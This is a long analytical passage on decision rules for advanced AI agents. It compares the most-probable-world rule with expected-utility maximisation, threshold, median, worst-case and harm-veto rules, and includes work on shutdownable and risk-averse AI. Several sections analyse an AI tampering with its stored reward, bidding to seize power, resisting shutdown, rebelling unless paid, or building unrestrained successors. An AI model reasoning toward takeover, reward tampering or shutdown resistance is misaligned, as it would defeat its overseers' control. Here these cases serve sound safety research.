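Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a newly hired professor in 1955, whose dean has three contracts available. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige costs only a little salary, but also prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The professor starts with A, pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

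A professor who knows the dean's plan can escape by stopping at C, but the dean can rearrange the offers. Suppose the dean first offers to end the conversation for a fee and let the professor keep A. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to exchange A for B, and after a second refusal, A for C. The professor would accept C at the last step and, foreseeing this, would accept B at the second. Because the professor foresees that too, and A is better than B even after the fee, the professor pays at the first step. The professor could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

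### Do capable agents have to maximise expected utility?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument inspired by Omohundro and Yudkowsky. An agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) behaves as if it maximises expected utility. An agent that violates an axiom is supposedly open to a money pump. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, so it should not be open to money pumps and should therefore behave like an expected-utility maximiser. The argument thus seems to rule out an advanced agent that follows the most-probable-world rule.

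Bales rejects every step of the argument. Nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents for violating continuity. The nearest case is an agent that would pay the same penny to avoid a 10%, 1% or 0.1% risk of some outcome, which is odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

Competent agents won't necessarily avoid money pumps either. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the professor's, yet companies survive. A flaw in an agent's preferences does harm only if somebody knows about it and can use it. Most real exploitation works through false information, superior knowledge or threats, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against these. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that could go into something else, and exact expected-utility calculations are intractable when the agent describes the world in enough detail.

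Finally, any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple may have wanted each item at the time they paid for it. The theory predicts behaviour only if we know what the agent wants and believes.

This last objection matters most for the rule. The state version amounts to maximising expected utility with certainty about s*, so the agent's preferences at any one time are as consistent as any maximiser's. The axioms do not require that certainty to be reasonable. Inconsistency can arise only when the agent's beliefs change.

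An agent can also avoid money pumps without satisfying all the axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a choice rule by Petersen that protects agents who cannot compare all their options. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has described "unlosing" agents, which begin with inconsistent preferences and an instruction not to lose anything pointlessly. Someone who prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland and San Francisco to San Jose could keep paying for taxis from one city to the next. An unlosing agent would ride from San Francisco to Oakland and on to San Jose, notice that the next ride would complete a circle, and stay there. Where it ends up depends on where it started, but Armstrong thinks that choosing a utility function in advance is just as arbitrary. As such an agent faces more choices, it behaves more like an expected-utility maximiser. One critic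 replied that an agent whose utility function depends on which choices it faces can still violate independence.

### Evidence that only rules worlds out

Suppose a repair agent has to dig up a burst water main. The burst is on the north side of town under hypothesis H1, which has probability 0.6, and on the south side under H2, which has probability 0.4. Digging on the correct side is worth 10, and digging on the wrong side is worth 0. Before the agent digs, a pressure test will indicate north or south, and it is right 90% of the time.

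| Fully specified state | Probability |
|---|---|
| Burst in the north, test points north | 0.54 |
| Burst in the north, test points south | 0.06 |
| Burst in the south, test points north | 0.04 |
| Burst in the south, test points south | 0.36 |

Under the state version, the agent considers only the state in the first row. It plans to dig north if the test points north, and it has no preference about what to do if the test points south, because that doesn't happen in this state. If the test does point south, two states remain. The burst is in the south in the likelier one, so the agent digs there, which doesn't contradict any of its earlier preferences.

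This holds in general if the states include everything the agent will observe, so that evidence only rules states out. Bayes' rule then raises the probabilities of all the remaining states by the same factor, so s* is still the most probable state unless the evidence rules it out (given a fixed way of breaking ties). If the evidence does rule out s*, the agent had no earlier preference about what to do in that case, and so none to reverse, because it had judged every plan by its result in s*.

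Nobody can therefore make a guaranteed profit from trading with such an agent. As long as s*, the most probable state, has not been ruled out, the agent accepts only trades that leave it at least as well off in s*, so there is always one state in which it loses nothing.

An agent that acts only on the most probable world can lose almost everything in the others. Someone could offer the repair agent 0.01, payable if the test points north, for its right to dig in the south. The agent accepts because it sees no use for that right. If the test then points south, which has a probability of 0.42, the agent will pay almost 10 to get the right back.

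### When the leading model changes

In the model version, H1 and H2 are world-models, and each includes the chance that the test is wrong. The agent plans as if H1 were true. Inside H1 the test still points south one time in ten, and whenever it does, it is misleading. But the agent's later self will not see it that way. A test that points south raises the probability of H2 from 0.4 to

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

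H2 is then the MAP model, and the agent digs south.

Before the test, the agent therefore expects to get 10 if it is bound to dig north, but only 9 if its later self is free to follow the test. It would pay up to 1 to cancel the test or bind its later self. This is a bad deal by its own probabilities, because following the test has an expected utility of 9 and digging north regardless has one of 6. An agent that treats a model as certain normally places no value on information about whether the model is true, but here it places a negative value on it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) argues that nobody should pay to avoid receiving information, since they are free to ignore it. The repair agent pays because it expects its later self to act on the information.

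*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes how outsiders can exploit a predictable change in an agent's preferences by selling it something now and buying it back for less later, or the reverse. Someone could charge the repair agent 0.5 for a contract that binds it to dig north and then, if the test points south, charge it 5 for a release. Whichever way the test points, the agent ends up worse off than if it had never dealt with the seller.

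An agent that foresaw the second offer would refuse the first, just as the professor could stop at C. But rearranging the offers, as the dean did, can still leave such an agent worse off. Suppose the agent is already bound to dig north and knows that someone will offer a release for 5 if the test points south. Its later self would accept. Inside H1, accepting would turn a result of 10 into −5 with probability 0.1, an expected loss of 1.5, so the agent will pay 1 now to stop the offer from being made. It then digs north and is 1 poorer whatever the test result. It could have kept the same arrangement for free by refusing both this deal and the later release. An expected-utility maximiser would not pay, because it would want the release in the same circumstances both before and after the test.

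*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) restates the classical result that an agent which departs from Bayes' rule can be led through a series of trades over time that guarantees it a loss. The repair agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, but it acts as if it had gone from certainty about H1 to certainty about H2, which no Bayesian update can do.

One remedy is what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice, in which an agent's present and later selves cooperate by sticking to a plan. But the best plan assuming H1 is true is to dig north whatever the tests show, so an agent that stuck to it would never act on H2, even if a hundred tests pointed south. An unlosing agent that refused the release because it had already paid for the contract would dig north with only a 14% chance of finding the burst.

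*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a similar agent, which acts on one model and switches to a competitor only if the competitor makes the data more probable by some factor above 1. Ba describes such an agent as consistent over time within a model, but treats a switch as a change in its basic assumptions. In the repair case, a test that points south is nine times as probable under H2 as under H1, so a threshold of 10 would keep the agent on H1 after one such test. A second would bring the factor to 81, so the threshold would only delay the reversal. Reluctance to switch can also make mistakes persist. In one of Ba's applications, investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and may never discover their error, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn the truth.

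### One episode at a time

BoMAI largely avoids this conflict between its present and later selves, because Cohen and colleagues have it use one model throughout each episode and count only that episode's reward. If the pressure test came halfway through an episode, BoMAI would keep planning with H1 and dig north, so it would have no change of mind to prevent. But it would be digging there even though its updated probabilities gave it a 14% chance of success.

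If the test came in one episode and the digging in the next, BoMAI could switch to H2 in between. But it would not give up any reward in the first episode to prevent the switch, because it would be maximising only that episode's reward. The conflict arises only if an agent replans with a new model while still caring about the same future rewards.

A short horizon can itself make an agent exploitable. Suppose that in every episode somebody offers BoMAI an extra 0.1 of reward now in return for 10 less in the next episode. BoMAI accepts every time, and in each episode from the second onwards it is 9.9 worse off than if it had always refused. An expected-utility maximiser with the same horizon would also accept, so the loss comes from the horizon rather than the rule. In the sealed room, only the operator could make the offer.

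### Changing which hypothesis comes first

A manipulator can exploit an agent without a series of trades if a small change in the agent's probabilities changes which world is most probable. Suppose the agent receives an invoice that is fraudulent with probability 0.51 and otherwise genuine. Paying a genuine invoice is worth 1, paying a fraudulent one is worth −100, and not paying is worth 0. An agent following the rule refuses to pay. If the fraudster then forges an email that lowers the probability of fraud to 0.49, the agent pays.

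For an expected-utility maximiser, the email raises the value of paying only from −50.5 to −48.5. Moving an amount δ of probability between states changes the expected utility of any act by at most δ × R, where R is the gap between the best and worst utilities. A maximiser would pay only if it received evidence about 104 times as probable for a genuine invoice as for a fraudulent one, whereas a factor of 1.05 is enough for an agent following the rule. Sometimes the fraudster doesn't have to change any probabilities, because getting that agent to distinguish two kinds of fraud can make "genuine" the most probable state.

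The advantage reverses when R is enormous. In Pascal's mugging, for example, a mugger can exploit a maximiser with a claim that barely changes its beliefs.

Economists have studied this kind of persuasion in people. In an extension of the framework in *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a persuader first has to discredit the model that a listener already holds. A credulous listener then acts as if the persuader's model were true, while a sceptical one takes the action the persuader wants only if every model consistent with the disclosed data supports it. An agent following the rule is in the credulous listener's position once another model becomes more probable than its old one. Wishful thinking might have a similar effect without any persuader. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) analyses people who adopt the single model that best fits what they observe, and shows how their preferences can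 distort the fit and change which model they adopt.

Manipulation can also backfire. Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, considers a seller who commits to a product test and faces a series of buyers. The buyers trust the test at first, but start treating it as meaningless if that model explains past results better by some factor. Suppose 30% of products are good, and buyers want at least an even chance of a good one. For a single sale, the seller's most profitable test passes every good product and three in seven of the bad ones, so that 60% pass and half of those are good. Each bad purchase multiplies the probability of the "meaningless" model relative to the trusted one by 1.4, and each good purchase multiplies it by 0.6. If the buyers switch at a factor of 2, three bad purchases at the start are enough. They then stop buying, learn nothing more about quality, and never switch back.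 A patient seller may therefore do better with a fully honest test, even though it sells only 30% of the products.

This protection depends on the buyers finding out what they bought. Ko proves that if the persuader wants them to choose an option that reveals nothing, such as staying out of the market, they never switch away from the persuader's preferred test.

### Would it build successors that follow the rule?

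An agent that can write software might build its own replacement or helpers, and its restraint then matters only if they are restrained too. The repair agent could choose among three successors to take over before the pressure test.

| Successor | Value in the most probable state | Value inside H1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of H1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Follows the model version | 10 | 9 | 9 |
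| Maximises expected utility | 10 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that follows the state version is indifferent between the successors, because in its state the test points north and they all dig there. If the maximiser is slightly quicker to build, the agent builds it. In the same way, a broom that follows the rule could hand the cauldron to a helper that fills it a little sooner and then guards it for ever. An agent that follows the model version would give up as much as 1 to get the successor that is certain of H1, which can never learn that H1 is false.

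An agent that acts on the most probable world has a reason not to build a maximiser that would take precautions which look useless in that world. The demolition agent would rather have a successor that skips the check. Bales similarly argues that if an AI with cyclic preferences built a successor without the cycle, the successor would sometimes pay for things that the original AI doesn't want. An agent that neglects improbable dangers is therefore unlikely to correct that neglect, even if it can rewrite itself.

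Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that another supposedly modest design is unstable. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. A maximiser does at least as well by the same utility function, so becoming a maximiser may be the satisficer's easiest way to reach that level. A commenter gave an example in which it is the only way. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a fair coin toss. She gets 8 if she loses, and can take 9 or hold out for 10 if she wins. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expectation is 8.5, below her target. Becoming a maximiser would make her hold out for 10, which raises her expectation to exactly 9.

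Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change, and that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy at the start. An agent following the most-probable-world rule already maximises inside the world it has picked, so the argument doesn't carry over to it directly. But one commenter's warning still applies, that a simple way to reach a modest goal is often to build a maximising helper, which may carry on after the goal is met.

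Armstrong also analysed an agent closer to this one. His *Anti-Pascaline agent* ignores the best and worst outcomes up to a small probability ε at each end, and chooses a policy for its whole future at once. That makes it stable, but it may have to delegate to helpers who apply the same cut-off to one decision at a time. Armstrong found that the agent should give them a smaller ε in some worlds and a larger one in others, so its successors need not gradually turn into ordinary maximisers. Suppose ε is 1%, so that a single ticket with a 0.75% chance of a prize isn't worth buying. If the helper will be offered two such tickets, the chance that at least one wins is about 1.5%, so the agent wants both and has to give the helper a smaller ε. If instead there is a 50% chance that the helper will be offered one ticket, and that ticket has a 1.5% chance of winning, the overall chance of a prize is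 0.75% and the agent doesn't want the ticket. The helper would buy it when offered, so the agent has to give it a larger ε.

The most-probable-world rule has the same difficulty with delegation. Suppose each of two cheap tickets has an independent 40% chance of winning. A helper that follows the rule and considers the tickets one at a time buys neither, because each will probably lose. If the agent considers only whether at least one ticket will win, the probability is 64%, so it wants both tickets and has a reason to build a helper that doesn't follow the rule. If it treats each combination of results as a separate world, the most probable is that neither ticket wins, at 36%, and it is content with a helper that buys nothing.

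## Do rules that keep several worlds in view do better?

An agent can resist long shots while considering more than one world. It could ignore only the very improbable worlds, judge each policy by its median result, prepare for the worst of several plausible models, or refuse any act that is dangerous on some plausible hypothesis. All of these rules except the median rule can be adjusted until they match or nearly match a version of the most-probable-world rule.

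### Ignoring very small probabilities

A threshold rule maximises expected utility after dropping every state whose probability is below some threshold ε:

EU_ε(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s), over the states with p(s) ≥ ε

Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* recommends a rule of this kind for AI systems and requires ε to be no larger than the probability of the most probable outcome. At that limit, only the most probable state is left (unless there is a tie), so the agent follows the state version.

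A moderate threshold restrains an agent without making it so careless. With ε = 0.01, the broom ignores the 0.001 chance that its cauldron leaks, so a tiny penalty for acting makes it stop. At the same threshold, an agent still considers a 5% chance that a building is occupied, or a 40% chance that a bid for power will fail. With ε at one in a million, the agent ignores Pascal's mugger, but the broom keeps guarding the cauldron.

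Yudkowsky has also suggested a lower bound on the probabilities that a limited AI considers. The difficulty is where to put it. Kaj Sotala's answer, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, depends on how many chances the agent will get. Suppose someone offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and the probability that they can and will do it is 10⁻²¹. A person who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion, and would still have a 99.9999999998% chance of never seeing one pay off. Sotala therefore proposes ignoring a probability if

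(number of deals with that probability in a lifetime) × (probability) < 1

In Sotala's example, an agent has 1,000 units of time to spend on one of three actions.

| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of paying off | Expected utility per attempt | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Total that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 10⁻¹⁴ | Astronomically large | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
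| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent chooses C. An agent that considered each attempt separately and acted on the most probable world would see no benefit in any of them, because each will probably fail.

A thought experiment in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) supports Sotala's reasoning. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin. Heads creates an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of agony to everyone on Earth. Accepting maximises expected utility because the prize is so large, but the chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. The usual long-run argument for maximising expected utility fails here, because accepting almost certainly does worse than refusing.

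Sotala concedes that a limit of one expected occurrence is probably too high, because people who followed it wouldn't wear seat belts. A lower limit would avoid this, but Sotala has no principled way to choose one. One commenter objected that the rule also depends on how people group risks. If an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases, someone who considers the diseases one by one ignores them all, although the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. Another reader suggested counting similar risks together, but admitted that it isn't clear which ones belong together. The first commenter also proposed an "inverse lottery" for people who ignore small risks. Of 10,000 players, one pays $20,000 and the rest receive $1 each, so the organiser makes $10,001.

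Razdan would set ε at or above the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception has broken down, which might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system. Razdan argues that if a hypothesis is less probable than that, a breakdown will always be a better explanation of any evidence for it. But this isn't true of every improbable hypothesis. Any particular sequence of 40 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻¹², yet an agent that watches the tosses should believe what it sees, because a breakdown could have produced countless other sequences and this one is no sign of a breakdown. Another objection is that the agent might ignore a grave but unlikely danger such as a nuclear meltdown. Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than a breakdown, and that specialised safety analyses can use other thresholds. A threshold as low as 10⁻¹⁰ would protect the agent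 from muggers but wouldn't solve the problem of the broom.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a dilemma for any rule about long shots. An agent with a guaranteed benefit is offered a series of trades, each of which makes the benefit a thousand times larger but 1% less likely. If the agent considers every trade an improvement, it ends up preferring an almost hopeless gamble to the guaranteed benefit, which is reckless. If it doesn't, then at some step it passes up a vastly larger benefit to avoid a tiny drop in probability, which is timid. It can avoid both only by giving up transitivity.

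An agent with a threshold of one in a million refuses the 1,375th step, where the probability of success falls from 1.006 to 0.996 in a million. If success and failure are the only two states, an agent following the most-probable-world rule refuses the 69th step, where the probability falls from 50.5% to just under 50%. Both agents are timid, but the second gives up much more. For an AI with a limited task, some timidity is probably worth accepting, because nobody needs it to pursue vast but very unlikely gains.

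Threshold rules also violate the independence axiom. Whether the agent wants a gamble can depend on whether a coin toss comes first, as it did for the lottery tickets in Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent*. Kosonen compares several ways of discounting small probabilities and finds that the money pump for independence is a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount them.

### Maximising the median

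The median result of a policy is the value m for which the agent has at least an even chance of getting m or more, and at least an even chance of getting m or less. A median maximiser chooses the policy with the highest median result. In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong argues that such an agent should choose one policy for its whole life instead of making each decision separately.

A median maximiser refuses a single bet that costs 0.2 and pays 1 with probability 0.3, because it will probably lose. If it has to accept or refuse 100 independent bets of this kind as a package, it accepts, because the median number of wins is 30, which would leave it 10 ahead. An agent following the state version refuses all 100, since the most probable single course of events is that every bet loses. Armstrong points out that the median is always within one standard deviation of the mean. As an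 agent faces more decisions, the spread tends to shrink relative to the mean, so a median maximiser behaves more like an expected-utility maximiser. The median maximiser still rejects Pascal's mugger, and it can compare gambles that have no mean.

Seat belts are also a hard case for this rule, because a median maximiser that considers them alone would never wear one if the lifetime chance of a fatal crash is below one half. Armstrong replies that people face many other dangers, and that a median maximiser would take most precautions once it considered them together. It would still accept a chance of death just below 50%. But if it also wants to avoid injuries, which are more common than deaths, it has to keep the chance of any accident below one half, which makes the chance of death much smaller.

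The same thing happens in the demolition case. An agent planning for one building demolishes it without checking, because the median result is that nobody is inside. If it plans for 100 such buildings together, it checks 87 and demolishes the other 13 unchecked. The chance that all 13 are empty is 0.95¹³, or 51%, so the median result is still that nobody is killed, but the agent has accepted a 49% chance of killing someone to avoid 13 short delays.

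One critic in the comments objected that the agent doesn't care how bad things get once it is in the worse half of its possible outcomes. House insurance, for example, is worth nothing to it, because losing a house is a bad outcome even with a payout. Armstrong answered that when the agent faces more decisions, differences between bad outcomes are more likely to affect the median. The critic thought this relied on the effects of separate decisions adding up, which Armstrong denied. The critic also asked why anyone would want an approximation to expected utility instead of expected utility itself. Armstrong answered that the two differ in rare, extreme cases, where expected utility produces strange recommendations or none.

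A bid for power is one of those rare cases. An agent might make only one such bid, and the result could outweigh everything else it does. Its other decisions would then hardly affect the median, so it would bid if it had a 60% chance of success.

Another commenter suggested a compromise: draw n outcomes at random, average them, and maximise the median of that average. With n = 1 this is the ordinary median, and as n grows it approaches the mean. The agent already declines the bid at n = 2, because the median of the average falls to 0.5, below the 0.8 it already has. It checks the building only if n is at least 14. As with the threshold, someone has to choose n with the worst outcomes in mind.

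### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans with several world-models at once. It takes its models in order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. If M is the resulting set, the agent chooses

π* = the policy π with the highest min V(π, ν), where the minimum is over the models ν in M

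The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models in M. If β is less than the posterior probability of the MAP model, M contains only that model, so the agent plans with it alone, as BoMAI does. Unlike BoMAI, this agent has no sealed room or episodes, and it plans for all its future rewards, giving later ones less weight.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that tampering with the stored reward gains 20 in the memory model and loses 40 in the operator model. If the memory model has a probability of 0.9 and the operator model 0.1, a MAP planner tampers, and so does a mixture planner, which expects to gain 14. A pessimist with β = 0.95 has to include both models, so it considers the loss of 40 and doesn't tamper. Cohen's forum post of the same title (2020) gives this informal reason why the agent wouldn't take over the world to control a keyboard. If one of its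 top models makes reward depend on how satisfied the operators are, a takeover looks bad in the worst case.

Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so a mentor again does the exploring. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their posterior probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is 0.

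Under BoMAI's Prior Support assumption, Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to 0. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that the agent's models are able to detect:

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment. The constant c compares it with a rival model that is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. As with the memory and operator models, evidence can't distinguish the two until E happens. If β is high enough, the rival stays in M, and any act that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or defers to the mentor.

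If w(μ) is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, β must be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1 for a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raised w(μ) to 0.5, β would only have to be within 5 × 10⁻⁶ of 1.

The theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to attempt to seize power, if it has never done so before and its models can detect a seizure. With the same probability, a seizure is also useless to it as a means to reward. The designers need only a rough idea of how hard the event is to compute, not a definition of it. But an act that eventually leads to disaster may be much harder to compute than the disaster itself.

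The theorem also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. A β high enough to prevent an unprecedented disaster will also prevent comparable breakthroughs unless the mentor makes them first. Cohen doubts how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust, and thinks it might never become much better than a human. The agent is also intractable, and practical approximations might lose the guarantee. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work for a newsletter on AI alignment, shared Cohen's doubt about usefulness but thought risk aversion in new situations was an underrated route to safety.

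Planning for the worst case does not always make an agent restrained. If β is 0.9999, the broom has to plan for the leak. Its worst-case score is then 0 if it stops and 1 if it guards, so it will accept any penalty below 1 to go on guarding, while an expected-utility maximiser will accept a penalty of only 0.001. Cohen and Hutter's agent is restrained because its range of models is so wide that, for any drastic new way of guarding the cauldron, one of them predicts that reward will stop for good.

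### Vetoing dangerous acts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a rule aimed at harm instead of reward. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, objects to training methods that settle on one hypothesis and ignore the other plausible ones. Even unlimited observations can leave several theories of cause and effect that fit equally well, so a system that relies on one of them may be confidently wrong about something vital. An AI should instead reject an act a if there is any hypothesis H for which

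P(H | data) × P(harm | H, a) > t

where t is a threshold. This is a filter, so the agent needs another rule to choose among the acts that pass.

With t = 0.01, the agent can't demolish the building unchecked, because the hypothesis that someone is inside scores 0.05 × 1, which exceeds t. But if the agent splits that hypothesis into ten equally likely ones, each placing the person in a different room, each scores only 0.005 and the demolition passes. The veto therefore depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities, just as the most-probable-world rule does. Adding the scores would solve this, but the sum is the ordinary average probability of harm, in which a correct hypothesis that predicts harm can be outweighed by the others.

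*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. It is safest to listen to whichever member predicts the most harm, while allowing for how plausible each theory is. In one version of the paper's rule, the agent ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm given by any theory the agent keeps is never below the true one. If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and δ is 1%, α has to be below 10⁻⁵. If α is 1, the agent keeps only the most probable theory.

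They tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The average reward from each arm depended on a hidden pattern that the agent had to infer, and the machine exploded if a single reward was too high. Before each of up to 25 pulls, the safeguard blocked any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a set limit. Over 10,000 episodes, an α close to 1 blocked few arms and led to frequent explosions. With an α close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost every arm, so the agent rarely exploded the machine but earned little. Intermediate values performed much like a safeguard based on the average over all theories. In a separate test with no blocking, the estimates made with a high α were usually too low for arms that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

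This is some of the most direct evidence against relying on the most probable world for safety, although the setting is artificial. It also illustrates the opposite problem, excessive caution, because a simple theory can fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless acts. Bengio and colleagues list this problem as open and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which acts are harmless.

In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior. If the approximation includes an implausible hypothesis, the AI may be too cautious, but Bengio thinks the serious danger is leaving out a plausible one that predicts harm. He hopes to reduce this danger by having the AI consider every theory that people have already proposed, so that it could miss only hypotheses that humans have also missed.

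Another objection is that doing nothing can also cause harm. If the building is about to collapse onto a busy street, the veto may rule out both demolishing it and leaving it alone. If inaction is exempt, the agent will stand by even when acting would be much safer. One reply is that early AI systems don't have to handle emergencies, and an AI that sometimes freezes could still do valuable research. But if it freezes too often, its designers will be tempted to raise the threshold until it acts, which would weaken the protection.

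### Changing what the agent wants

Two recent proposals aim to restrain an agent by shaping its preferences, without changing its probabilities. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that have preferences between possible lives of the same length but no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is. If u_l is the expected utility of an act given that the agent's life has length l, the agent maximises the sum of u_l over all possible lengths.

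In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it at a cost of one paperclip.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows it, because doing so gets it one more paperclip whether its life is short or long. Thornley compares such agents to maximisers that are certain they can't affect the probability of shutdown. An agent following the state version acts as if it were certain of a single future, so it ignores either the early shutdown or the late one. Thornley's agent plans for both and can still invest. It will give up $1 now for $3 later, because it gains a net $2 if its life is long and loses only $1 if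 its life is short.

The method has gaps. An agent might happen to build a factory on top of its off switch. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its power. If it expects 10 paperclips after resisting and surviving, the sum for resisting rises from 2 to 10, and it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. The agent's incomplete preferences can also expose it to money pumps, but Thornley argues that it can avoid these through resolute choice.

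Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to care less about each additional unit of resources. Its main example is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and otherwise gets nothing. If it cooperates, it expects people to pay it with a probability of 51%. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would demand more than 98% of the universe, because 0.51 × 0.98 is just under 0.5. With the function above, the AI cooperates for about $394, because 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) is just over 0.5.

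As a reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter points out, such an AI still maximises expected utility, so it weighs the chance that a rebellion would fail. If it has a 60% chance of succeeding if it rebels and a 99% chance of being paid if it doesn't, about $94 is enough to stop it rebelling. An agent that acts on the most probable world would rebel for any prize larger than the payment, because in the most probable world the rebellion succeeds.

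The main limitation is that no payment is enough if the AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems may be in this position, and hopes that earlier systems can help align them. A reader worried that AI systems would then rebel only when it was too late to stop them, leaving people without warning. The reply was that an AI could reveal its misalignment in return for payment, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion.

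### The demolition and the bid for power

The table applies the four rules to the two decisions, with the most-probable-world rule for comparison. It treats each state as a separate model or hypothesis, and each decision as the only one the agent will face.

| Rule | Demolition (5% chance that someone is inside) | Bid for power (60% chance of success) | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
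| Most probable world | Demolishes | Bids | A different partition, or a different most probable state |
| Ignore probabilities below 0.01 | Checks | Declines | A threshold above 0.05 for demolition or 0.4 for the bid |
| Highest median | Demolishes | Bids | Planning for many buildings; a chance of success below one half |
| Worst case, β = 0.99 | Checks | Declines | A β below 0.95 for demolition or 0.6 for the bid |
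| Veto, t = 0.01 | Checks | Declines if seizing power counts as harm; otherwise depends on the rule that chooses among permitted acts | A higher t, more finely divided hypotheses, or a different definition of harm |
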